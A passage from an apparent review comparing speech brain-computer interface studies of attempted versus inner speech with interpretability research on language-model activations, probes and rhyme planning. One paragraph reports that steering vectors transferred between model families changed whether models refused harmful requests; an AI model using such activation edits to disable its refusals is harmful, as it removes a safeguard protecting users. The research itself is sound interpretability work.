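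The second row closely resembles the case of Card's transformer, where adding one vector corrects for a new day. A light fine-tune is therefore like a new day for the same person, and a short calibration may be enough.

Some evidence suggests that decoders can still work after a model is fine-tuned, even without calibration. The verbaliser that named the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow" had no training on the altered models, so it could evidently still decode some of their activations. Its success doesn't show how much accuracy was lost, because the original models had no such secret to find. The fine-tuning was also narrow, and months of further training might change the activations far more.

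T12's recordings change from day to day, but "cup" still means the same to her and she still attempts to say it in much the same way. Fine-tuning can change the behaviour itself. A model might learn to choose its rhymes later, or to write "light" where it used to write "night". If a probe then stops predicting "night", the probe may have failed or the model may no longer prepare that word. Researchers can separate these explanations only by collecting new examples of what the fine-tuned model writes and training a second probe on them. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the information is still in the activations but has moved.

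A company may also train a new model from scratch and give it the same name as an old one. In that case there is no reason to expect directions found in the old model to mean anything in the new one, and using the old decoder on the new model is more like using it on another person than on another day.

### From one model family to another

A probe for one family of models usually can't run on another, because it has one weight for each number in the activation and different models have activations of different lengths. T12's decoder can't run on the 512 measurements from Card's participant for the same reason.

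Activation vectors of equal length wouldn't be enough to make a decoder work on another model. Training starts from random numbers, so the direction that stands for "night" in one model could stand for something unrelated in another. The layers may not correspond either, and model families differ in where they store information about a coming rhyme. Token positions can also differ, because some models lack the separate paragraph-break token that Gemma 2 9B has.

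Researchers can connect two models by giving them the same texts. If $h_A$ is model A's activation for a piece of text and $h_B$ is model B's, they look for the matrix $M$ that best converts one into the other:

$$\min_M \sum_{\text{texts}} \lVert h_A - M h_B \rVert^2$$

The probe for model A can then score $M h_B$. This is Tang and Huth's alignment idea, with texts in place of stories and films. The method requires data from model B but no labels, so nobody has to find examples of the plan in model B first.

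Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, learned such mappings between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used the mappings to transfer steering vectors, including some that changed whether a model refused harmful requests, and the second model's output changed as expected. This suggests that the models represent some of the same things in ways that a learned mapping can connect. But refusal is a broad behaviour that chat models learn in training, and a specific plan for a later word or action may not transfer as well.

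The mapping can also lose information about a plan even when its average accuracy is high. It is fitted to minimise total error, so it gives most weight to whatever varies most between texts, such as subject, language and style. If information about a plan accounts for 0.1% of the variation, the mapping could reproduce the other 99.9% and lose the plan completely. Researchers therefore need to test the transferred probe on plans in the second model, even if the two models match well overall.

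Transfer between people also has a different benefit from transfer between models. A new BCI user has to attempt every calibration sentence, so cutting thousands of sentences to 200 spares that person weeks of effort. A new model can generate 100,000 labelled couplets without anyone's help, so researchers can train a new probe. Transfer between models becomes useful when the behaviour is rare. For example, a developer may have many examples of an old model preparing a harmful action, because someone trained it to do so, but none from the new model.

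## Telling speech a person intends from speech they only imagine

A speech BCI trained on attempted speech might also respond to inner speech, and so print something the person never meant to say. Kunz and colleagues measured this risk in four people with implants in motor cortex and tested two ways of reducing it.

Two of the four were T12 and Card's participant. T16, a 52-year-old woman, had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before she joined the trial, and strangers can't understand her speech. T17, a 33-year-old man with ALS, can move only his eyes and depends on a ventilator.

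### Seven words, seven ways

The team chose seven short, common words of similar length that shared no phonemes. The participants tried to say each word aloud, mouthed it, imagined the movements of saying it, imagined the sound of saying it, imagined listening to it, heard a recording of it, and read it silently.

In three participants, a simple classifier recognised the words above chance in all seven conditions, using half a second of activity from the lower part of area 6v. For T12, it was right 97.9% of the time when she attempted the words and 72.6% when she imagined the movements. For T16, it was right more often when she was only listening (92.1%) than when she attempted the words aloud (80.0%). In T17, the upper part of 6v contained information about most kinds of inner speech. Recognising a word from activity in motor cortex therefore doesn't show that the person is trying to say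 it.

The brain might distinguish attempted speech from inner speech by using unrelated patterns of activity for each. A decoder trained on attempts to say "cup" would then fail to recognize the word when a person only imagined saying it. Alternatively, inner speech could produce the same pattern more weakly, perhaps too weakly to move the mouth.

The recordings fit the second possibility. Kunz's team subtracted the average activity for each condition, so that only the differences between words remained, and these were highly correlated across conditions in every array but one of T17's. The differences were smaller for inner speech. In T12, the distance between the patterns for two imagined words was about 52% of the distance for attempted words. In simplified form,

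$$x_{\text{attempted}} \approx m_{\text{attempted}} + p_w \qquad\qquad x_{\text{inner}} \approx m_{\text{inner}} + s\,p_w$$

where $x$ is the recorded activity, $p_w$ is the pattern for word $w$, $s$ is a number below 1 (about 0.5 for T12), and each $m$ is the average activity for that condition.

### Imagined sentences

The researchers then built a BCI that decodes inner speech in real time. They trained the decoders on up to an hour of inner speech, along with earlier recordings of attempted speech. Three participants imagined sentences shown on a screen, each using the method they could repeat most consistently. T12 imagined the movements of speech, and T16 imagined the sound. In the large-vocabulary tests, Card's participant imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out.

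| Test | Word error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words, Card's participant | 14% | 9.9% to 20.2% |
| 50 words, T12 | 24% | 18.5% to 28.0% |
| 50 words, T16 | 33% | 21.8% to 41.1% |
| 125,000 words, best of three tests | 26% | 15.5% to 32.3% |
| 125,000 words, worst of three tests | 54% | 42.5% to 65.3% |

Press reports gave the system's accuracy as 74%, but that figure reflects only the best large-vocabulary test, which had a 26% error rate. A summary from NINDS, the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, gives the full ranges. The three large-vocabulary tests, with Card's participant and T16, had only 15, 25 and 29 sentences. Even the 26% error rate is about ten times the 2.5% that Card's participant reached with attempted speech and a vocabulary of the same size. The participants still preferred inner speech because it took less effort.

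The 74% figure also doesn't measure how well a decoder can read private thoughts, since the participants were deliberately imagining sentences for it. A better test of accidental decoding is to train a decoder only on attempted speech and then run it on inner speech. Kunz's team did this offline with 30 sentences from each of the three participants and a 50-word vocabulary. The decoder did better than chance for all three, so a BCI built for attempted speech can pick up inner speech without any training on it.

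However, the chance level again comes from shuffled sentences, which is a lenient comparison. For T12, the decoder printed many more words than she had imagined saying, including many duplicates. Its output was related to her inner speech but would have been hard to read.

### Inner speech that nobody asked for

Private inner speech might differ from sentences that someone imagines on request. Kunz and colleagues therefore gave people tasks during which they might silently talk to themselves, without telling them to.

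In one task, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up. She had to remember them during a delay and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers expected her to repeat "up right up" in her head. They trained classifiers on the last two seconds of the delay to tell apart pairs of sequences that differed in one arrow. In the lower part of 6v, the classifiers did better than chance for all three positions.

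That activity could have come from the arrows themselves or from preparing to move her hand, so the team added two controls:

- **A single arrow.** T12 saw the same symbols and made the same movements, but had so little to remember that she probably didn't need words. The classifier could not identify the direction.
- **Three connected lines.** She saw a simple line drawing and reproduced it from memory. This also required a series of three hand movements, but she could remember it as a picture. Again, the classifier failed.

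The failures are informative because T12 was evidently preparing to move. The upper part of 6v, which responds to hand movements, contained information about the movements in these tasks, but the lower part had no detectable sign of the preparation.

The team also asked T12 to remember arrow sequences either in words or as images. She made no mistakes with either method, but the classifiers were more accurate for all three positions when she used words. Classifiers trained on her attempts to say the direction words also worked while she was silently remembering them. In T16, the effects were weaker and appeared only after the go cue and only for the first arrow.

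So a BCI can pick up words that someone silently uses as a memory aid. But each classifier only had to choose between two known sequences, and the researchers knew what T12 was trying to remember, so the method would be of little use to someone who didn't know the task.

Decoding the counting task required less knowledge of the answer. Card's participant and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 that had a particular shape and colour. The team decoded their brain activity during the counting with a network trained on inner speech and a language model that contained only the numbers from one to twenty.

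This language model ignored the order of the numbers, so any rise in the decoded numbers had to come from the recording. An ordinary model assigns a high probability to "six" after "four, five", so it could produce a rising count from very little neural evidence. The decoded numbers rose by an average of 0.48 per position for Card's participant and 0.33 for T16, compared with the 1 that perfect decoding of someone counting one by one would give. The researchers found no such trend when they applied the same method to imagined sentences, joined together to match the length of a counting trial.

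The result is good evidence that the participants were counting in words and that the decoder picked up some of this. However, a decoder that can output only numbers will turn any inner speech into numbers. With the usual large-vocabulary language model, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for Card's participant and 2.0 for T16, although each had at least ten items to count. Someone who didn't already know that the participants were counting would have had trouble telling from this output.

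The most open-ended test used prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie" or "think about your favorite food". On other trials, participants had to clear their minds. For Card's participant, the decoder printed an average of 22.3 words after prompts about quotes, lyrics and other verbal material, compared with 5.8 when he was supposed to clear his mind. For T16, the averages were 9.3 and 4.6. The trials were similar in length, so the difference wasn't due to extra time.

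The text itself was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz's team chose not to publish it, partly for privacy and partly because nobody could tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking. The number of decoded words may indicate that someone is thinking in words, but the test doesn't show that the decoder can recover those words. The count is also an unreliable indicator, because the decoder still produced several words when participants were trying to clear their minds. The researchers say they could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

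### The motor-intent dimension

If inner speech is only a weaker copy of attempted speech, a decoder could easily confuse a faint attempt with vivid imagining. But the comparison of the seven words left out any difference in average activity between inner and attempted speech (the $m$ terms above). The researchers recorded each condition in a separate block of trials, so drift during the session could have caused such a difference.

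They repeated the experiment with attempted and imagined words in random order within the same block. This time the averages clearly differed in all four participants. The team called the direction of this difference the motor-intent dimension and calculated it as

$$v = \frac{c_{\text{attempted}} - c_{\text{inner}}}{\lVert c_{\text{attempted}} - c_{\text{inner}} \rVert}$$

where each $c$ is the average of all trials of that kind, across all seven words. To remove the dimension from a recording $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along $v$:

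$$x_{\text{res}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Here is an invented example with only two measurements, where the first depends on the word and the second on whether the person is trying to speak:

| What the person does | Recording | With motor intent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts "cup" | (4, 6) | (4, 0) |
| Attempts "blue" | (−4, 6) | (−4, 0) |
| Imagines "cup" | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Imagines "blue" | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) |

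The averages are (0, 6) for attempted speech and (0, 1) for inner speech, so $v$ is (0, 1). After $v$ is removed, a decoder can still tell "cup" from "blue" by the sign of the first number, but it can tell an attempted "cup" from an imagined one only by the size of that number, which is much less reliable in noisy recordings.

The real data behaved similarly. With the motor-intent dimension intact, a classifier choosing among all 14 combinations rarely mistook attempted speech for inner speech. Without that dimension, it still identified the words about as well, but it was significantly worse at telling whether the participant had attempted or imagined them. The difference in average activity between attempted and inner speech was about as big as the difference between words in T12, T16 and T17, and bigger in Card's participant.

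T17's results are the most informative about what this dimension represents. The other three participants move their mouths or make sounds when they attempt to speak, so their recordings could partly reflect feeling those movements and hearing those sounds. T17 can do neither, yet his recordings showed the same separation, so some signal connected with trying must remain even when no speech movement follows.

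The name still goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Any two conditions whose average activity differs have a direction that separates them, and this one may partly reflect the extra effort or attention people may use when they attempt a word instead of imagining it. The researchers also removed the dimension from recordings without changing anyone's brain activity. Their results therefore show that a decoder can use the dimension to detect an attempt to speak, but not that the brain uses it to decide whether to move the mouth.

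### Two safeguards

The first safeguard is for BCIs that decode attempted speech. Kunz's team trained a network on both attempted and imagined sentences, labelling the attempted ones with their phonemes as usual and all the imagined ones as "silence". The network could then learn to ignore inner speech by using the motor-intent dimension or any other difference between the two kinds of speech.

The network trained to stay silent during inner speech was nearly as accurate on attempted speech and produced very little output for inner speech. The team used a strict test, counting any phoneme during an imagined sentence as a failure. But they ran this test only offline, on recordings of participants imagining sentences on request. They didn't test whether the network also stays silent while someone is silently counting, remembering lyrics or arguing with themselves. Card's decoder for attempted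 speech had already stayed quiet at the right times without this extra training.

A BCI designed to decode inner speech can't use this method, because it would block everything the user tries to say. For these systems, the researchers tested an imagined keyword. The decoder printed text only if it detected "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because it has a complex sequence of sounds and rarely comes up otherwise. T12 imagined each of 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without.

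The system responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 93.23% to 99.97%). It was much less accurate at decoding what followed the keyword, with a word error rate of 43.45% even though the vocabulary had only 50 words.

This is a promising result from one person on one day, but everyday use would be more demanding. Half of the test trials contained the keyword, while a user might go hours without imagining it. Even if the system never unlocked by mistake in the 40 trials without the keyword, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would extend to about 9%. Someone who imagines hundreds of sentences a day would need a far lower rate. The keyword also controls only what the system prints, so anyone with access to the recordings could run a different decoder on them.

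### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

A language model can also represent a concept in its activations that it isn't about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic tested this by asking Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the control condition, the models were told not to think about the word. They wrote the same sentence in both conditions, so the written text couldn't explain any difference in their activations.

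To measure how strongly a model represented aquariums, Lindsey recorded its activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, which gave a vector for the concept. The cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at each token of the written sentence measures how strongly the concept is present at that token.

In every model tested, the score was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In most models, even the lower score was somewhat above the level for unrelated words. The gap between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end.

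In the older Claude 3 models, the concept's representation was still above baseline at the last layer, where it could influence the choice of the next token. Lindsey compares this to a "motor impulse". In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had returned to baseline by the last layer, so the model represented the concept "silently".

The wording of the prompt matters because both instructions contain the word "aquariums", and the model can attend to it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to think about it. But statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced little or no gap, so the effect depends on more than whether the word appears in a positive or negative phrase. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark the word as worth attending to, using a mechanism that normally helps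 a model stay on a topic it has to write about.

The return to baseline doesn't require a mechanism for holding words back, either. The last layers have to predict the next token, and if the model gives one token a very high probability, they may represent it so strongly that little else remains. The representation of aquariums would then disappear from the last layer only because the next word was something else.

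### What later experiments found

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a different way of reading the activations. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to write. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

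$J_\ell$ is the average effect, over a thousand texts, of a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the last layer at the same position or any later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers, which the team calls the "motor" regime, it changed to "edly", the rest of the word. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, before the lens again switched to the next token.

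This supports Lindsey's finding that a concept can be present in the middle of the network without reaching the output. But the lens can't show whether the model will write "orange" later, because $J_\ell$ combines effects on the next token with effects on every token after it. So words the model is about to write and words it might write if asked can both score highly.

Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling the model to focus on it, but more often than giving no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning the concept could be almost as effective as telling the model to focus on it.

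Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, examined a more common situation, in which a prompt tells a model to avoid a topic. They discarded any replies that mentioned the topic, then used probes to look for it in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' scores were higher for these prompts than for prompts that didn't mention the topic. At the last token, the difference was greatest in layer 3 and shrank in later layers, much as one might expect if the model reads the instruction and then writes about something else.

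However, when the prompt described the forbidden topic without naming it, the difference was greatest in layer 32, the model's last. A topic's presence in the last layers is therefore not a reliable sign that the model is about to write about it. A probe for a forbidden topic could also detect the topic when the model is obeying the instruction to avoid it.

A third study, *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), used Gemma 3 27B, which accepts images as well as text. The model wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object in the picture, while the prompt told it either to imagine a different object or not to think about that object. For 95% to 99% of 150 concepts, the object was more strongly represented when the model was told to imagine it, from layer 37 through the last of its 62 layers. In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept had returned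 to baseline by the end of the network. The two measures differ, since the Gemma percentages count even a very small difference between the two instructions, but the result suggests that fading in the last layers may not be a general rule.

### Whether a model meant to write a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments relates more closely to intention. Lindsey forced a model to answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced answer, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word. Adding the vector afterwards didn't have this effect.

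The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations when it judges whether an answer was its own. But the vector came from a prompt in which the model was about to talk about bread, so the vector could encode both the idea of bread and a readiness to write about it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues didn't find this effect in their version of the test. They forced Gemma to give the wrong name for an object in a picture and added the matching vector beforehand. Gemma accepted the wrong name in at most 1.3% of cases. It may have checked the answer against the picture, which was still available. The model and the task were different, so this doesn't refute the result for Claude, but it shows that the effect isn't universal.

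Nobody has yet shown an equivalent of the motor-intent dimension in a language model, which would be a single direction that separates "about to write this word" from "only considering it" for any word. These studies instead found differences between layers and differences in how strongly a model represents a concept.

Researchers could closely follow the method Kunz's team used to look for a direction that separates words a model is about to write from words its activations only represent. They would collect activations from just before the model writes "cup", and from positions where the activations represent "cup" but the model writes something else. They would do the same for many other words, subtract one average from the other, and test the resulting direction on words they hadn't used. The prompts would have to be as similar as possible, or the direction might only separate two kinds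 of instruction. Unlike Kunz's team, they could then add the direction to the activations while the model was running and see whether it began to write the word that had only been represented.

How models choose words would limit even a successful search. Suppose a model gives "cup" a probability of 60% and "mug" 40%, and a random draw decides between them. Its activations before the draw are the same whichever word it then writes, so they can show how likely "cup" is but can't contain a final decision to write it.

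## Telling a plan a model uses from information it only carries

Decoding a later word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If researchers erased all information about "12" from the activations at "4", the model would still write 6, 8, 10 and 12, because it only needs the current number to work out the next one.

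*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims about information on a possible future: that the activations contain it, that the model worked it out, and that it affects what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence, and even the first can be hard to establish. Sion looked for traces of paths that a model could have chosen in small artificial worlds but didn't. In one design, a probe could identify the path the model chose and then find the right answer by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice but the unchosen path that led onwards was different. The probe was right 52.1% of the time on these pairs, too close to chance (50%) to count as a success. As with other failed decoders, this doesn't show that the information was absent.

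### Two conditions for a latent plan

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model has a latent plan only if one of its internal representations meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept later, with at least one token in between.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

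Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin doesn't affect the word in between.

Suppose researchers replace a representation $r$ with another one, $r'$, and the wording before the later word $t$ changes from $c$ to $c'$. The conditions then amount to

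$$p(t \mid r) > p(t \mid r') \quad \text{(forward)} \qquad\qquad p(t \mid c) > p(t \mid c') \quad \text{(backward)}$$

The backward condition requires more than a change in wording. The original wording must also lead to $t$ better than the new wording does.

In a hypothetical example, a couplet's first line ends in "fright". Researchers replace one activation with the corresponding activation from a couplet about pain, then let the model write the second line.

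| Second line after the replacement | What it suggests about the activation |
|---|---|
| "and hoped that dawn would end the night" | The model doesn't use it for the rhyme, or has the same information elsewhere |
| "and hoped that dawn would end the rain" | It determines the rhyme but not the words before it |
| "and watched the windows streaked with rain" | It determines the rhyme and also shapes the words before it |

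A probe might predict the rhyme equally well from this activation in all three cases.

### Why a model writes "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first tested for plans that reach just past the next word. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the expected completion is "an accountant". The model has to write the article first, but the right article depends on the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an".

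Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but the "an" cases are more informative because a model could get every "a" case right by always writing "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did always write "a". Accuracy on "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% only at 14 billion.

The smaller models could often predict the noun, since they usually wrote it when the researchers supplied the right article. In a similar test, models had to say how many animals remained after some had left, and small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb before it.

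To find out what made the largest model write "an", the researchers used transcoders. A transcoder is an extra network that imitates one of the model's MLPs and breaks the MLP's computation into many features, most of which are inactive at any time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. At the word "is", features for "accountant" were already active, and they activated other features that made the model more likely to write "an".

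The researchers then changed the noun features in two ways:

- **Ablation:** where a model had chosen the right article, they set the noun features to zero. This made the correct article less likely, but almost only when it was "an".
- **Boosting:** where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the noun features by five. This made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

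Neither change had much effect on the "a" cases. "A" is far more common than "an" in English, so a model can write it by default and needs information about the noun mainly when the correct article is "an".

Boosting random features didn't help, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. The noun features might still have affected the output directly, if the vector for "accountant" pointed partly towards "an" in the model's vocabulary. The researchers checked this by holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. The effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through later features, such as those for writing "an".

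The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer noun features were active than when they got it right. The 14-billion-parameter model had many noun features active in both cases, so its remaining errors probably have another cause.

One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first half of a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar effects for "is" and "are", and that the model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a unit.

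Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left if there had been seven and four were lost. Steering the model towards the answer "1" at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they instead inserted "is" into the answer themselves, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number the model was going to give, as well as the verb. Across all the questions, however, steering changed the number only occasionally.

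The mechanism is also narrow. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing the noun features had little effect. In ten Chinese sentences, where the noun determines the measure word before it (like "loaf" in "loaf of bread"), swapping one noun's features for another's produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for each common task.

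### Swapping rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An article comes only one word before its noun, but a rhyme can require preparation across a whole line. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The team found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the comparison "like a starving", which suits a rabbit. The features for "rabbit" therefore met both conditions in this couplet.

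The team also injected words that the model hadn't been preparing. When they activated the features for "green" at the line break, the model could end the line in "green" even when it didn't rhyme. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Injection shows that the model can write towards a word when that word's features are made strongly active. Suppression is better evidence about what the model does by itself, because it removes features that were already active.

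The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Maar and colleagues point out that other researchers can't reproduce the experiments because Anthropic hasn't released the model.

### Rhymes in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a method that takes less compute and works on any open model. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme family to another. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Only two of the weakest rhymers, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, did substantially worse.

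This shows forward planning at most. To test for backward planning, the team measured whether a second line leads to its rhyme even when the model can't see what it has to rhyme with:

1. The model writes a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. The model supplies a new last word.
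4. The researchers count how often this word belongs to the original rhyme family, here "-ick".

In every model, the original rhyme family reappeared more often than other rhyme families appeared by chance. When the team had steered the line towards a new rhyme, the new rhyme family reappeared about as often as the original did in ordinary lines, so the steering had changed the wording in a way that suited the new rhyme.

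Maar and colleagues also steered the models' answers to questions. Steering an answer from "elephant" to "whale", for example, should change the article before it from "an" to "a". The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. Based on these results, the team calls implicit planning a universal mechanism.

The test with the deleted first line doesn't show how early the preparation begins. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B ended the second with "every trick". When the team steered it towards "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain" instead, but the opening words, "And stood for years, enduring", were the same. So a model can pass the test by fitting only its last two or three words to the rhyme.

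The team traced this effect in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, components that each draw information from particular earlier positions in the text. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the wording only near the end of the second line. In four examples, setting only these two heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the shift towards the new wording.

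### Late rhymes in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in Qwen-3 but reached a more sceptical conclusion. They gave the models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and at least a matching vowel about 80%.

The model's circuits suggested that it begins the second line with little preparation. As that line nears its end, features that detect this become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the sound it has to rhyme with. These features then influence the remaining words.

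The researchers tested this by weakening the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. In the two largest models, the words before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

But the new wording didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from the original and new second lines, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both. The change in wording therefore provided no clear evidence of backward planning.

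The study found some short-range exceptions. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active while the model wrote "in the", just before "night". The researchers then boosted features of this kind in the middle of unrelated stories. They counted a success if the model wrote the word, stayed coherent and adjusted the preceding words to fit. Even the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in only about 10% of cases.

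### A rhyme that probes can read but most models don't use

Ma and Rui compared what probes can decode from a model with what the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, their probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. Accuracy was clearly higher there than at the first word of the second line, so the information wasn't spread evenly along the text. In Gemma-3, this gap appeared at every size and grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

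They then used activation patching on five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because results for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. Replacing the line-break activations in every layer at once redirected 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B but no more than 7% in any of the other 13 models, including those in which the probes could read the rhyme.

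In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves during the computation. In early layers, replacing the activation at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stops working, and replacing the activation at the line break starts to work instead. Most of this transfer occurs through five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route redirected 57% of completions, close to the 63% from replacing the whole activation.

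### Why the rhyme studies disagree

| Study | Models | Position where changes altered the rhyme | Evidence that earlier words prepare for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in individual poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Last word in all; line break clearly in only two sizes of model | Yes, in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | Little, and only at short range |
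| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70 billion parameters | Last word in most; line break in one | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. In the early layers, the activation at "fright" represents little more than the word itself, so replacing it with the activation for "fear" is close to editing the prompt. One of Ma and Rui's successful examples replaced the last word's activation at the first layer they tested, before the model could have done much with the word. A successful replacement there shows that the second line depends on the word it has to rhyme with, but not that the model has already prepared "night".

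The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because it contains no rhyming word that researchers could overwrite. The studies agree on this narrower question. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also found it in Gemma3 27B, the only one of the two they tested, and neither team found much in Qwen3 or Llama 3. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to resemble the two Gemma models, although Lindsey's team didn't examine the last word of the first line for comparison.

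Model size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. The difference may come from training or architecture, but none of the studies identifies the cause.

Even at the line break, the model may have stored only the sound that rhymes with "fright", which narrows the choice but still leaves "night", "light" and "kite" possible. Maar and colleagues tried steering towards either "night" or "light" at the line break. This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, much less than steering towards a whole rhyme family did. The evidence that a model had already chosen particular words comes mainly from Claude.

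The tests for backward planning also differ. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the wording of the second could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it supplied the last word. That steering may have let the model find a rhyme for almost any wording, so their test could have missed slight preparation. Maar's test is more sensitive, but the preparation it detects may begin only a word or two before the rhyme. It can therefore be true both that planning occurs in every model and that models seldom plan far ahead.

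The type of intervention seems to matter less. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiments using steering vectors, they got the same pattern in their three largest models, though the effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B was stronger, at 85% to 95%. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for selecting rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so their 40% may understate how strongly these features control the rhyme.

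Negative results also need care, because a model can store the same information in two places. Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the end of the first line while it wrote the second. Blocking either the last word or the line break did little damage, but blocking both made the model fail. Researchers who had blocked only the line break might have concluded that the model doesn't use it. Similarly, Ma and Rui's results show that a new rhyme at the line break can't override the last word in most models, but they don't strictly show that those models ignore the line break.

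Many models adjust the last few words of a line to suit a rhyme, but only a few are known to rely on information at the line break before the second line begins. The studies therefore don't show that all models plan their rhymes in advance.

### A formal test that allows "can't say"

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already tried to settle such questions with a fixed procedure. They looked for features that promote a word the model will write later. They then subtracted each feature's direction $d$ from an earlier activation $h$,

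$$h' = h - \alpha d$$

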